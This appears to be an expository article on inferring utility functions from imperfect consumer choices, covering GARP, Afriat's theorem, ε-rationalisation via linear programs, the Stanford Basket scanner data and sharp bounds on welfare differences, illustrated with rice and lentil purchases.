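# Inferring a Utility Function from Imperfect Choices with Revealed-Preference Bounds

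## Choices, utility functions and exact revealed preference

Revealed preference, which Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938, is a method in economics for working out what people want from what they choose. An analyst records which options a person could afford and which one they took, and infers that they liked it at least as well as the others. From many such records, the analyst tries to recover a utility function, a rule that gives every option a number, with higher numbers for options the person likes better. The exact form of the method assumes that every choice was the best one available. But people misjudge prices and buy out of habit, and their choices then often fit no utility function.

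The problem matters in practice because governments judge policies partly by what people have chosen. *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guidance on appraisal, lists revealed preference among its methods for valuing social costs and benefits. In 2003 the US Office of Management and Budget told agencies to prefer such evidence to survey answers, other things equal, reasoning that people bear the consequences of their real decisions. The Bureau of Land Management (2013) quotes this instruction. The same problem arises whenever someone tries to infer what people value from how they act. For example, a programmer who infers a driver's goals from how the driver steers has to allow for steering errors.

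### One shopper in two weeks

An analyst observes a shopper buying rice and lentils twice, at different prices. A bundle is a list of quantities of goods that a person could choose, so (4, 4) means four kilograms of rice and four of lentils. The numbers in this example come from *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* (Chen, Lanier and Quah, 2024), and the foods are our addition.

| | Rice, per kg | Lentils, per kg | Bundle bought | Spent | Cost of the other week's bundle |
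|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $2 | $1 | (4, 4) | $12 | $9 |
| Week 2 | $1 | $2 | (2, 5) | $12 | $12 |

In week 1 the shopper bought (4, 4) but could have bought (2, 5) for $9 and spent the remaining $3 on more of either food. If more food is always better, (4, 4) must be strictly better than (2, 5). In week 2 the shopper bought (2, 5) but could have bought (4, 4) for the same price, $12, so (2, 5) must be at least as good as (4, 4). No ranking of the two bundles satisfies both conclusions.

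The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, rules out this pattern at any length. *x* R *y* means the person chose *x* when *y* cost no more, and *x* P *y* means the person chose *x* when *y* cost strictly less. GARP holds if no chain of these relations starts and ends at the same chosen bundle and includes a P. The shopper's two weeks form the shortest possible cycle. With a year of records, the analyst also has to look for cycles through many weeks in which no two purchases conflict as a pair.

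A utility function rationalises a dataset if every observed choice is the best affordable one under it. Utility must also increase with quantity, because otherwise a function that gives every bundle the same number would rationalise any dataset, as Chambers and Echenique (2025) point out in *Empirical welfare economics*. By Afriat's theorem, some continuous, increasing utility function rationalises a finite set of purchases if and only if the purchases satisfy GARP. The theorem comes from Afriat (1964), *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data*, a discussion paper that was published in a journal in 1967. Varian (1982), in *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, named GARP and showed how to test data, recover preferences and forecast demand without assuming any particular formula for utility.

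The theorem works through a set of inequalities. Let *xₜ* be the bundle bought at observation *t* and *pₜ* the prices, and write *pₜ·x* for the cost of a bundle *x* at those prices. The analyst looks for a utility number *Uₜ* and a positive number *λₜ* for each observation such that, for every pair *s* and *t*,

*Uₛ ≤ Uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ)*.

Here *λₜ* is the utility of one more dollar at observation *t*. If *xₛ* cost no more than *xₜ* at the prices *pₜ*, the last term is zero or negative, so *xₛ* gets no higher a number than the bundle the person chose. The analyst can use these numbers to build a full utility function, whose value at any bundle *x* is the smallest value of *Uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ)* over all the observations. This function is increasing and concave, which means roughly that extra quantities add less and less utility. So if any increasing utility function fits a person's purchases,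 a concave one does too.

The inequalities have no solution for the shopper, because week 1 requires *U₁ − U₂* to be at least *3λ₁*, which is positive, and week 2 requires it to be at most zero.

### What consistent choices reveal

A very small change makes the shopper consistent. Suppose that in week 1 the shopper had bought about 3 grams less rice and 7 grams more lentils, with the bill still $12. At week 2 prices that bundle costs $12.01. The shopper could no longer afford it in week 2, so the second purchase doesn't reveal a preference over it, and the cycle disappears. A swap a hundred times smaller would also work. As Chen and her co-authors' example shows, consistent datasets lie arbitrarily close to this inconsistent one.

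The repaired inequalities require *U₁ − U₂* to be at least *3λ₁* and at most *0.01λ₂*, so an extra dollar must add at least 300 times as much utility in week 2 as in week 1. The exact theory allows this because its units of utility have no meaning. If a function *U* rationalises the purchases, then so does *U*³ or any other transformation that keeps the order of the numbers, because the best affordable bundle stays the same. An analyst can therefore conclude that the shopper ranks one bundle above another, but not how large the gap is.

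The data can also rank bundles the shopper never bought. In the repaired data, (6, 1) cost $13 in week 1, more than the shopper could spend, so it can't be compared directly with the week 1 purchase. But it cost only $8 in week 2, when the shopper chose (2, 5) instead. So (6, 1) ranks below (2, 5), which ranks below the week 1 purchase. The bundle (1, 11) cost $13 in week 1 and $23 in week 2. The shopper could afford it in neither week, and it contains less rice than either purchase. Some utility functions that fit the data put it above the week 1 purchase and others put it below. Chambers and Echenique collect every comparison that follows from chains like these together with the assumptions that utility is increasing and concave, and find that the resulting order is typically highly incomplete. A government that wants to know whether a policy leaves someone better off will often be unable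 to tell from that person's choices, even when the person has chosen perfectly.

### Utility measured in money

Many policy questions need more than a ranking. To weigh a subsidy against its cost, an official has to know how much better off it makes people, in dollars. Economists usually get there by assuming quasilinear utility, in which a person values a bundle *x* together with leftover money *y* at *u(x) + y*. Someone with income *I* then chooses *x* to make

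*u(x) + I − p·x*

as large as possible. One more dollar kept always adds exactly one unit, so a difference in *u* is an amount of money. If *u*(a) − *u*(b) is 5, the person would give up $5, and no more, to have bundle a in place of bundle b. Only differences count, since adding the same constant to *u* everywhere changes no choice.

In Afriat's inequalities the assumption amounts to setting every *λₜ* to the same number, which one may take to be 1. Brown and Calsamiglia, in *The Strong Law of Demand*, proved this equivalence, and also that quasilinear utility fits a demand function exactly when the function is cyclically monotone. The condition comes from adding inequalities. If the person chose *xᵣ* at prices *pᵣ*, then for any other purchase *xₛ*,

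*u(xₛ) − u(xᵣ) ≤ pᵣ·(xₛ − xᵣ)*,

since otherwise the extra utility would have been worth the extra spending. Add such inequalities around any cycle of purchases and the unknown utilities cancel, leaving a sum of spending differences that must not be negative. For a cycle of two purchases the condition becomes *(pₛ − pᵣ)·(xₛ − xᵣ) ≤ 0*. With a single good, that is the familiar law of demand: when the price rises, the quantity does not.

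This test is stricter than GARP. The repaired shopper passes GARP but cannot have quasilinear utility, because the week 1 choice would imply that the first bundle is worth at least $3 more than the second, and the week 2 choice would imply that it is worth at most one cent more. The ordinary ranking fit both choices because the value of a dollar could change 300-fold between them, which quasilinear utility does not allow.

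The assumption also implies that a richer person with the same *u* buys the same bundle and keeps more money. Allen and Rehbeck (2020), in *Counterfactual and Welfare Analysis with an Approximate Model*, say the model is most often criticized for this absence of income effects. The simplification is tolerable for lentils but poor for housing. In return, the analyst can compute a measure of welfare from prices and quantities. Brown and Calsamiglia, in *The Nonparametric Approach to Applied Welfare Analysis*, showed that consumer surplus is a valid measure of people's welfare when their purchases meet the conditions for quasilinear utility. Consumer surplus is the difference between what people would have paid for their purchases and what they did pay.

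### Many utility functions, or none

Suppose now that only the price of rice varies and the shopper has quasilinear utility. The shopper buys 2 kilograms when rice costs $3 a kilogram and 4 kilograms when it costs $2. How much better is 4 kilograms than 2?

At $3 per kilogram, the shopper declined two further kilograms that would have cost $6, so those kilograms add at most $6 of utility. At $2, the shopper bought them for $4, so they add at least $4. The choices do not determine the exact value within that range. A utility function that rises by $2 for each kilogram between 2 and 4 fits both purchases, and so does one that rises by $3 for each, given a suitable shape elsewhere. The shopper's choices are consistent, but the shopper never faced a price that would distinguish between the two functions.

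The admissible set consists of all the utility functions that fit the data at the stated level of error, which is zero in the exact method. Here it contains infinitely many functions, for which *u*(4) − *u*(2) ranges from 4 to 6. A bound is sharp if tightening it would require more data or assumptions. Both of these bounds are sharp because some admissible function reaches each one. Allen and Rehbeck add that any weighted average of two admissible functions is also admissible, so every value between the bounds is possible too. The data give no reason to favour the middle of this interval.

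Observing purchases at more prices narrows the range. If the analyst also sees the shopper buy 3 kilograms at $2.50, then the third kilogram is worth between $2.50 and $3 and the fourth between $2 and $2.50. Together they are worth between $4.50 and $5.50, a range half as wide as before.

Some weeks later, the shopper buys 5 kilograms at $2.10. The earlier purchase of 4 kilograms at $2 implies that the fifth kilogram is worth at most $2, but the new purchase implies that it is worth at least $2.10. No utility function satisfies both bounds, so the admissible set is empty.

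The problem extends beyond the fifth kilogram. A bound on *u*(4) − *u*(2) is the largest or smallest value of that difference over the admissible set, and an empty set has no such value. The analyst could previously place the difference within a dollar but now has no bounds on anything, even though the first three purchases have not changed. Allen and Rehbeck make the general point that any violation of an exact model, however small, leaves it without coherent predictions or statements about welfare.

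Slips like this are normal, and Chen and colleagues report that both observed and experimental datasets often fail the exact GARP test. Varian (1990), in *Goodness-of-Fit in Optimizing Models*, complained that such tests have no room for an error term, so the data either pass or fail. He thought exact optimisation was an implausible hypothesis to begin with, and held that nearly optimising behaviour is just as good for most purposes. On that view, a failed test is a poor reason to discard the data. The analyst needs to know how far the choices fell short of exact optimisation, and what they still imply once one allows for the shortfall.

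### Choices that are good enough

Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing helps to explain why a person with definite preferences might not choose the best option. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), Simon described how a person who has to search for options decides how good an option ought to be, then takes the first one that meets that standard. The person doesn't have to work out whether further search would be worthwhile, a calculation that may be harder than the original decision.

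Simon's example in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) is the sale of a house. The owner regards $15,000 as acceptable and anything above it as satisfactory. One may object that a rational owner would still prefer $25,000 to $16,000. Simon's first reply was that the owner may not have both offers at the same time, because they may come one at a time and the owner must accept or refuse each before seeing the next.

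Simon also doubted that orderly purchases are good evidence of maximising. Demand generally falls when prices rise, but he cited the economist Gary Becker's point that a price rise changes what households can afford, and that this alone would tend to reduce purchases under many decision rules, including irrational ones. A shopper who passes GARP behaves as if maximising some utility function, but may not actually be doing so.

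Allen and Rehbeck (2018) brought satisficing into revealed preference in *Satisficing, Aggregation, and Quasilinear Utility*. In their model, the shopper has a true quasilinear utility function and picks bundles that come within ε dollars of the best available. A utility function ε-rationalises the data if every observed choice is within ε dollars of the best available under that function. The Afriat index instead measures how far one must shrink the shopper's budgets to remove the contradictions in the data. Some analysts attribute the contradictions to data error, where the shopper chose well but someone recorded the purchase incorrectly.

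Allen and Rehbeck's approach differs from Simon's in two ways. First, Simon's seller judges an offer against a fixed aspiration, not against the best available offer. An owner who accepts $16,000 loses $9,000 if a later buyer would have paid $25,000, and nothing if no better buyer exists, so a fixed aspiration does not by itself keep the shortfall below any fixed ε. The second difference is more fundamental. Simon wanted a theory for people who have no general and consistent utility function for comparing unlike things, whereas Allen and Rehbeck assume that the function exists and that only the choices are imperfect. They need this assumption because without a utility function there would be no utility difference to bound.

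## Finding the smallest error that explains the choices

An analyst who suspects a shopper of satisficing sees only prices and quantities, never the utility function. Allen and Rehbeck (2019), in *Assessing Misspecification and Aggregation for Structured Preferences*, an early version of their satisficing paper, show how to find the smallest error that would explain the purchases. Their definition allows every purchase the same shortfall. A quasilinear utility function *u* ε-rationalises the data if, for every observation *t* and every bundle *x*,

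*u(xₜ) − pₜ·xₜ ≥ u(x) − pₜ·x − ε*.

The left side is the value the person got from the purchase, minus its price. The right side is the same quantity for any other bundle, minus an allowance of ε dollars. Setting ε to zero gives the exact model.

Economists more often handle a poor fit by adding a random term to the utility of each option. Under that approach, a person who bought an unusual amount of coffee in March had an unusual taste for coffee that month and benefited from satisfying it. The method here keeps the error separate from *u*, so it treats the person's tastes as unchanged and the March purchase as worse than the best one available. The analyst doesn't count the shortfall as a benefit.

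### From a function to a list of inequalities

The definition compares each purchase with every possible bundle, which is an infinite number of comparisons, and the function *u* is unknown. But suppose the analyst looks only at the bundles the person bought at some point. Write *uₜ* for the utility of the bundle bought at observation *t*. Putting *xₛ* in place of *x* in the definition for observation *r*, and rearranging, gives

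*uₛ ≤ uᵣ + pᵣ·(xₛ − xᵣ) + ε* for every pair *r* and *s*.

These are Afriat's inequalities with the value of a dollar fixed at one and ε added. Any function that ε-rationalises the data must satisfy them. Allen and Rehbeck also prove the converse, that if some list of numbers *u₁, …, u_T* satisfies the inequalities, then some continuous, increasing and concave utility function ε-rationalises the data.

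Some ε always works. If every bundle had the same utility number, then the most a person could gain by changing a purchase would be the money spent on it, so an ε as large as the biggest bill satisfies every inequality. The analyst wants the least such ε, written ε*, and finds it by solving

minimise ε over ε ≥ 0 and *u₁, …, u_T*, subject to the inequalities above.

This is a linear program, meaning that the quantity to minimise and the constraints are linear in the unknowns, and standard software solves it quickly. With *T* observations, it has *T* + 1 unknowns and about *T*² constraints. The number of goods hardly matters, because the program uses only the total cost of each bundle at each set of prices.

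### Three purchases of rice

A shopper buys rice on three occasions.

| | Price per kg | Quantity | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase 1 | $1 | 10 kg | $10 |
| Purchase 2 | $2 | 4 kg | $8 |
| Purchase 3 | $3 | 6 kg | $18 |

The price and quantity both rose between the second purchase and the third, which breaks the law of demand. GARP would not detect this because rice is the only good in the records, so a larger purchase is always preferred and no cycle can arise. The two purchases conflict in how much money they imply the rice is worth.

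At $2 the shopper declined two more kilograms that would have cost $4, so those kilograms should be worth at most $4. At $3 the shopper bought them for $6, so they should be worth at least $6. An allowance of ε loosens both conclusions:

*6 − ε ≤ u(6) − u(4) ≤ 4 + ε*.

The two sides are equal when ε is 1, which makes the extra two kilograms worth exactly $5, and no smaller ε works. The remaining inequalities, which concern the first purchase, hold strictly when ε is 1, so ε* = 1.

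An error of $1 is a tenth of what the shopper spent on the first occasion, an eighth on the second and an eighteenth on the third. These fractions do not measure the error against the benefit the shopper got from the rice, which could be much larger than the bill.

For any two purchases, the same reasoning gives what Allen and Rehbeck call the approximate law of demand:

*½(pₛ − pᵣ)·(xₛ − xᵣ) ≤ ε*.

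Here the price rose by $1 and the quantity by 2 kilograms, and half their product is 1. Because the formula multiplies the two changes, the same ε permits a larger rise in quantity when the price rises less. An ε of $1 permits a rise of 2 kilograms after a $1 price increase, but 20 kilograms after a 10-cent increase. A low ε* may therefore mean that the shopper chose well, or only that prices were too stable for bad choices to cost much.

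### Going round the cycles

Longer datasets can contain conflicts that no pair of purchases reveals. To find them, rewrite each inequality as

*pᵣ·(xᵣ − xₛ) ≤ uᵣ − uₛ + ε*.

The left side is the money the person would have saved at observation *r* by buying bundle *xₛ* instead. Now take any cycle of *M* purchases, pair each one with the next, and add the inequalities. The utilities cancel, as they do in the exact model, and dividing by *M* leaves

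*(1/M) × [pₜ₁·(xₜ₁ − xₜ₂) + pₜ₂·(xₜ₂ − xₜ₃) + … + pₜₘ·(xₜₘ − xₜ₁)] ≤ ε*.

The bracket is the total the person would have saved by buying the same bundles in a different order. The utility would have been the same, so the person wasted that money. Therefore, ε must be at least the average waste per purchase in each cycle. The three rice purchases form five cycles.

| Cycle | Total saving | Average per purchase |
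|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 → 1 | −$6 | −$3.00 |
| 1 → 3 → 1 | −$8 | −$4.00 |
| 2 → 3 → 2 | $2 | $1.00 |
| 1 → 2 → 3 → 1 | −$10 | −$3.33 |
| 1 → 3 → 2 → 1 | −$2 | −$0.67 |

Only the swap between purchases 2 and 3 saves money. Buying 6 kilograms at $2 and 4 kilograms at $3 would have cost $24, but the shopper spent $26 on the same 10 kilograms.

A further argument shows that ε* is exactly the highest floor, or zero if every floor is negative. Treat the purchases as towns and let *pᵣ·(xₛ − xᵣ) + ε* be the length of the road from *r* to *s*. Some roads may have negative length, but if ε is at least the average waste on every cycle, no round trip has a negative total, so there is a shortest route from any starting town to every other. Fix a starting town and let *uₛ* be the length of the shortest route to *s*. This length cannot exceed that of the shortest route to *r* plus the road from *r* to *s*,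 which is the inequality the analyst needs.

In practice, analysts solve the linear program instead of listing the cycles, because 26 observations can produce more than 10²⁵ cycles but fewer than 700 constraints. Solving the program also identifies the worst cycle, through the weights in its dual, a companion problem that assigns a weight to each constraint. The dual puts half the weight on each of the two comparisons between purchases 2 and 3. An analyst can use these weights to trace ε* back to particular purchases and check whether someone mistyped a price.

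### Building a utility function that fits

The shortest routes also supply a utility function. Start from purchase 2 with ε = 1. The route to purchase 3 has length 4 + 1 = 5 and the route to purchase 1 has length 12 + 1 = 13, so the utilities of 4, 6 and 10 kilograms are 0, 5 and 13. Draw a line through each of these points with a slope equal to the price paid there, and at every quantity take the lowest line. After adding a constant so that no rice gives no utility, the result is

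*u(x) = the smallest of 3x, 2x + 5 and x + 16*.

Each of the first 5 kilograms is worth $3 to this shopper, each of the next 6 is worth $2, and every kilogram after that is worth $1. At $1 a kilogram, the shopper could do best by buying 11 kilograms, for a net gain of $16, but bought 10 and gained $15. At $2, the best net gain is $5 and the shopper got $4. At $3, the best is zero and the shopper lost $1.

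All three purchases fall short by exactly $1 under this function, but ε only sets the maximum shortfall. If the value of a kilogram drops to $1 after the tenth instead of the eleventh, the first purchase is the best available and the other two still fall short by $1. Both functions belong to the admissible set at ε = 1, along with infinitely many others.

Weighted averages of admissible functions remain admissible when ε is positive, so the admissible set is convex. If *u* and *v* both satisfy the definition, multiplying the inequality for *u* by a weight *α* between 0 and 1, multiplying the one for *v* by 1 − *α*, and adding the results gives the inequality for *αu* + (1 − *α*)*v*, because the cost terms and ε are the same in both. The set therefore has no gaps or separate pieces, which later makes it possible to compute bounds on utility differences with linear programs.

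The smallest error, ε*, is a minimum, and the real shopper may have made larger mistakes that happen to be consistent with each other. A single purchase always gives an ε* of zero, and new purchases can raise ε* but never lower it, because each one adds cycles and removes none. Calculating ε* therefore doesn't show whether it is a sensible amount of error to assume.

### The worst choice or the average choice

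The worst cycle alone determines ε*, so this cap depends on the size of the worst mistake but not on how often the person makes it. If the shopper had made 97 further purchases of 10 kilograms at $1, ε* would still be $1, even though only two purchases in a hundred would conflict. It would also be $1 if the shopper had repeated the conflicting pair ten times.

We can instead give each purchase its own error *εₜ* and minimise the total. Allen and Rehbeck show that this is also a linear program, with *εᵣ* replacing ε in each inequality. For the rice data, *u*(6) − *u*(4) must lie between 6 − *ε₃* and 4 + *ε₂*, so the errors on the second and third purchases must add up to at least $2. The smallest possible total is $2, an average of 67 cents per purchase. With the 97 extra purchases, the average would be 2 cents.

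Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2026), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, prove that this least total equals the largest profit a trader could make by exploiting the shopper. The trader sells the shopper each bundle at the going price and buys the same bundles at the same set of prices, reassigned to make the total cost as low as possible. With the rice, the trader buys 6 kilograms at $2 and 4 kilograms at $3, sells the 6 kilograms at $3 and the 4 kilograms at $2, and keeps $2. Optimal transport is the branch of mathematics that studies such matching problems, such as assigning bakeries to cafés at the lowest total delivery cost.

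The proof has two halves. First, for any utility function and any reordering of the bundles, the shopper's total shortfall is at least what the reordering would have saved, because the utilities cancel as they do around a cycle. Second, Lanier and his co-authors show that once the trader has found the cheapest order, the reordered purchases contain no further waste. Some quasilinear utility function therefore rationalises them exactly, and under that function the shopper's total shortfall is no more than the trader's profit.

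The two measures can lead to different conclusions about preferences. Capping every error at $1 means that the second and third purchases must each be off by exactly $1, so the two extra kilograms are worth exactly $5. Minimising the total allows any split of the $2 error between those purchases. If the whole mistake was buying too little at $2, the extra kilograms are worth $6, and if it was buying too much at $3, they are worth $4. The first answer is exact because the analyst chose to minimise the largest error, not because the purchases show that the shopper erred equally both times. The cap also allows a shortfall of up to $1 on the first purchase, whereas minimising the total allows none.

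Lanier and colleagues also give a reason to prefer the average. A shopper may choose perfectly but have the wrong prices in mind, perhaps last month's. If the imagined prices follow the same distribution as the real ones and the purchases are varied enough, the utility function that minimises average waste approaches the shopper's true one as records accumulate. The rice shopper could be such a person, since someone who mixed up the $2 and $3 occasions would have had good reason to buy 6 kilograms on one and 4 on the other. But the assumption about distributions rules out a shopper who always thinks prices are lower than they are. The cap can be used without explaining where mistakes come from, as long as one can defend a ceiling on their size.

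### Grocery purchases of 494 households

Allen and Rehbeck applied the cap to the Stanford Basket Dataset, which contains supermarket scanner records for 494 households from June 1991 to June 1993. They used only food purchases, grouped them into 375 brand-level goods and 26 four-week periods, and calculated a separate ε* for each household.

No household fits quasilinear utility exactly. The mean ε* is $31.96 per period and the median is $28.59, against average spending of $213.75. Individual households range from $5.73 to $156.42. The mean is about 15% of the food bill, which is a large error for a model that people often treat as a harmless approximation. But ε* is a cap on the loss in each period, so the typical household need not have lost $32 every time.

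Some of that sum may not reflect mistakes. A household would also violate the model if its income changed or its children developed a taste for a new cereal. Allen and Rehbeck show that if changing tastes alter the value of a household's purchases by at most δ dollars, the measured ε* can exceed the household's real optimisation error by as much as δ. A household that stocks up in one period and eats from the cupboard in the next also looks inconsistent, because the scanner records purchases, not meals. The renamed paper describes all of the individuals as satisficers, but the scanner data cannot confirm that interpretation.

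When one averages the households' purchases in each period and treats the averages as a single consumer's choices, those choices fit quasilinear utility exactly, with an ε* of zero. Allen and Rehbeck treat the households as a sample from a larger population and report a 95% confidence interval of $0 to $3.17 for this ε*. Even the top of the interval is below the ε* of the most consistent household.

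Part of the improvement is guaranteed when all households face the same prices. Averaging the inequalities across households then gives the same inequalities for the average utilities, quantities and errors, so the ε* of the average consumer never exceeds the average of the individual ε*s. General utility maximisation has no such guarantee, because every member of a group may satisfy GARP while the group's average purchases violate it.

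The theorem guaranteed only that the error would be at most $31.96. How far the error falls below that depends on whether people's deviations offset each other. Allen and Rehbeck give an example with two people. When the price of a good rises from $1 to $2, one person goes from buying 2 units to 6, and the other from 6 to 2. The first has an ε* of $2 and the second an ε* of zero. Their average purchase is 4 units at both prices, so its ε* is also zero. The deviations would not have cancelled if both people had bought more as the price rose. The first person still wastes money even though the average fits perfectly. This hardly matters for forecasting total sales, but an official cannot use the average to judge how well individual households are doing.

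To see how quickly the errors cancel, Allen and Rehbeck drew random groups of households, with replacement, 1,000 times for each group size. The average ε* fell from about $32 for one household to $7 for groups of 10, $3 for groups of 25 and 20 cents for groups of 494. No group of fewer than 11 households was exactly consistent, and 63% of groups of 494 were. A draw of 494 typically repeats some households and leaves others out. GARP is much easier to satisfy. About 20% of single households pass it, as do 70% of groups of 10 and 98% of groups of 50.

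Averaging over many people does not by itself make data look rational. If purchases were independent random draws unrelated to prices, the chance that the averages over *T* periods fit quasilinear utility exactly would be 1 in *T*! (*T* × (*T* − 1) × … × 1), however many people were averaged. For 26 periods, that is about 1 in 4 × 10²⁶. When Allen and Rehbeck replaced all the households' records with purchases drawn at random from all periods, none of the simulated averages passed. When they replaced half the households' records, about 40% passed.

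The size of the error is a much weaker test than exact consistency. In the simulations with random purchases, the average consumer's ε* was at most about $2, because the mean of many random baskets barely changes between periods, which keeps any violations small. An average ε* of $2 or $3 could therefore come from households that ignore prices. The real averages fit the model exactly, which is better evidence that these households, taken together, respond to prices roughly as the model predicts.

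## Bounding the utility difference between two options

Suppose a food bank could give the rice shopper 10 kilograms instead of 4, and its manager wants to know how much the extra 6 kilograms are worth to the shopper. Infinitely many utility functions fit the three purchases at ε = 1, and they imply different values for the extra rice. The analyst can't tell which function is right, but can find the largest and smallest values they imply.

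For two options *x¹* and *x⁰*, Allen and Rehbeck define the upper bound as the largest value of *u(x¹) − u(x⁰)* among all utility functions that ε-rationalise the data, and the lower bound as the smallest. If no function reaches the extreme, the bound is the limit that the functions approach. *u* does not yet have to increase with quantity.

Allen and Rehbeck use the term measurement wedge for the uncertainty about utility that arises because observed choices may not be optimal. "Measurement" here means measuring utility, so the term doesn't cover mistakes in the records. The measurement wedge is the only allowance for error these bounds need, because the food bank decides how much rice to give, so nobody has to predict what the shopper would buy at a new price.

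### From single purchases to chains

If the shopper bought *xᵣ* at prices *pᵣ*, the definition of ε-rationalising limits how much better any other bundle *xₛ* can be:

*u(xₛ) − u(xᵣ) ≤ pᵣ·(xₛ − xᵣ) + ε*.

The difference in utility is at most the difference in cost, plus the allowance for error. If the shopper also bought *xₛ*, at prices *pₛ*, then swapping the two purchases gives a lower bound on the same difference:

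*u(xₛ) − u(xᵣ) ≥ pₛ·(xₛ − xᵣ) − ε*.

At $2 a kilogram, the shopper bought 4 kilograms and declined another 6 that would have cost $12. With a $1 allowance, those 6 kilograms are worth at most $13. At $1 a kilogram, the shopper bought 10 kilograms. The last 6 cost $6, so with the same allowance they are worth at least $5. The direct comparison therefore bounds *u*(10) − *u*(4) between $5 and $13.

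The remaining purchase, 6 kilograms at $3 per kilogram, narrows this range. The shopper paid $6 for the fifth and sixth kilograms, so they are worth at least $5. When buying 10 kilograms at $1 per kilogram, the shopper paid $4 for the last 4, so those are worth at least $3. The fifth through tenth kilograms are therefore worth at least $8 in total.

Allen and Rehbeck's general formula searches over chains of this kind. A chain for the upper bound starts at the purchase of *x⁰*, passes through any number of other purchases without repeating one, and ends at *x¹*. If the purchases in the chain are *t₁, t₂, …, t_M*, with *t₁* the purchase of *x⁰*, then the upper bound is the smallest value, over all chains, of

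*pₜ₁·(xₜ₂ − xₜ₁) + pₜ₂·(xₜ₃ − xₜ₂) + … + pₜₘ·(x¹ − xₜₘ) + Mε*.

For each link, the analyst values the change of bundle at the prices the shopper faced at the start of that link and adds one ε. For the lower bound, the analyst runs chains from *x¹* to *x⁰* instead and takes the negative of the smallest total. The rice purchases allow two chains in each direction.

| Chain (kg) | Difference in cost | Allowance | Conclusion about *u*(10) − *u*(4) |
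|---|---|---|---|
| 4 → 10 | $12 | $1 | at most $13 |
| 4 → 6 → 10 | $4 + $12 = $16 | $2 | at most $18 |
| 10 → 4 | $6 | $1 | at least $5 |
| 10 → 6 → 4 | $4 + $6 = $10 | $2 | at least $8 |

The bounds are $8 and $13. The costs in the two best chains are $10 and $12, so $2 of the $5 range comes from the gaps between the prices the shopper faced, and the other $3 is an allowance for error.

With a longer dataset, reusing the linear program that found ε* is easier than listing the chains. The analyst fixes ε, then solves the program twice, first to maximise and then to minimise the difference between the two utilities.

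### Why no tighter bounds are possible

Every admissible function satisfies every link, so the difference must be at least $8 and at most $13. Showing that these bounds are sharp also requires admissible functions that reach them.

The function built earlier from the shortest routes reaches the upper bound. Under that function, each of the first 5 kilograms is worth $3 and each of the next 6 is worth $2, so the fifth to tenth kilograms are worth $3 + $10 = $13. For the lower bound, suppose that each of the first 4 kilograms is worth $3, each of the next 2 is worth $2.50, and every kilogram after that is worth 75 cents. Then the fifth to tenth kilograms are worth $5 + $3 = $8. This function also fits all three purchases, with a shortfall of exactly $1 on each. For example, at $1 a kilogram, the shopper should have stopped at 6 kilograms but paid $4 for 4 more that were worth $3, wasting $1.

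The same construction works for any dataset. Give *x⁰* a utility of zero and give every other bundle the total of the cheapest chain that leads to it. Now take any purchase *xₜ* and any bundle *x*. Following the cheapest chain to *xₜ* and then adding a link to *x* is one way to reach *x*, so the cheapest way can't cost more:

*u(x) ≤ u(xₜ) + pₜ·(x − xₜ) + ε*.

This is the condition for ε-rationalising the data. If the extra link leads back to a purchase already in the chain, the analyst can remove the loop without raising the total, because no loop has a negative total when ε is at least ε*. The function is therefore admissible, and by construction it gives *x¹* exactly the value in the formula.

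Every value between the bounds is also possible, because weighted averages of admissible functions are admissible. For example, averaging the function that reaches $13 and the one that reaches $8, with weights of two fifths and three fifths, gives a difference of $10.

These bounds are sharp only when the allowed error is $1. If it is smaller, no utility function is admissible, and if it is larger, both bounds move outwards.

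### When a longer chain helps

Going through 6 kilograms improved the lower bound by $3 but would have made the upper bound $5 worse. Inserting a purchase *m* into the link from *r* to *s* means that the analyst values the last part of the change at *pₘ* instead of *pᵣ*. This lowers the total by *(pᵣ − pₘ)·(xₛ − xₘ)*, and the additional link costs ε. The longer chain is better only if

*(pᵣ − pₘ)·(xₛ − xₘ) > ε*.

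For the move from 10 kilograms down to 4, the left side is (1 − 3) × (4 − 6) = $4, which exceeds the extra $1. For the move from 4 up to 10, it is (2 − 3) × (10 − 6) = −$4. Paying $3 a kilogram is evidence that the shopper values rice highly, so this purchase can raise a lower bound, but it doesn't help show that the rice is worth less than $13.

Because each link loosens the bound, there is also a limit to what an analyst can learn from more data. For example, a second shopper's purchases might lie on a straight demand line, from 4 kilograms at $3 to 10 kilograms at $1. These purchases fit quasilinear utility exactly, but the analyst still allows for mistakes of up to $1. The upper bound on *u*(10) − *u*(4) then depends on how many intermediate purchases the chain includes.

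| Stops between 4 kg and 10 kg | Difference in cost | Allowance | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $18 | $1 | $19 |
| 7 kg | $15 | $2 | $17 |
| 6 kg and 8 kg | $14 | $3 | $17 |
| 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 kg | $13 | $6 | $19 |

If the analyst allowed no error, adding stops would bring the upper bound down towards $12, the area under the demand line between 4 and 10 kilograms. Consumer surplus is usually calculated from that area, a method Brown and Calsamiglia justified for exact choices. With a $1 allowance, the upper bound never falls below $17 and the lower bound never rises above $7, however many purchases on the line the analyst observes. More records can fill the gaps between prices, but they can't remove the uncertainty from allowing each choice to be wrong by $1.

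A smaller allowance reduces this uncertainty, but less than proportionally. With an allowance of 6 cents, the best chain has ten links and the upper bound is $13.20. The allowance is about a seventeenth of what it was, but the upper bound's distance from $12 has fallen only from $5 to $1.20.

### What the food bank can conclude

Every admissible function ranks *x¹* above *x⁰* if the lower bound is positive, and *x⁰* above *x¹* if the upper bound is negative. The lower bound of $8 therefore shows that the shopper is better off with 10 kilograms of rice than with 4. The analyst didn't have to assume that more rice is better or that the shopper always chooses well.

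A single purchase shows that the chosen bundle was better than a cheaper one if the shopper gave up a saving larger than ε, the largest mistake the analyst allows for. If ε is $1 and the shopper passed up a saving of only 60 cents, the choice may have been a mistake.

When one bound is negative and the other positive, some admissible functions rank *x⁰* higher and others rank *x¹* higher. The shopper may still care a lot about which option they get, since the bounds could be −$50 and $80. But the bounds limit how much the shopper can lose if an official chooses the wrong option. If they are −$2 and $3, an official who gives the shopper *x⁰* instead of *x¹* makes them at most $3 worse off, and one who gives them *x¹* instead of *x⁰* makes them at most $2 worse off.

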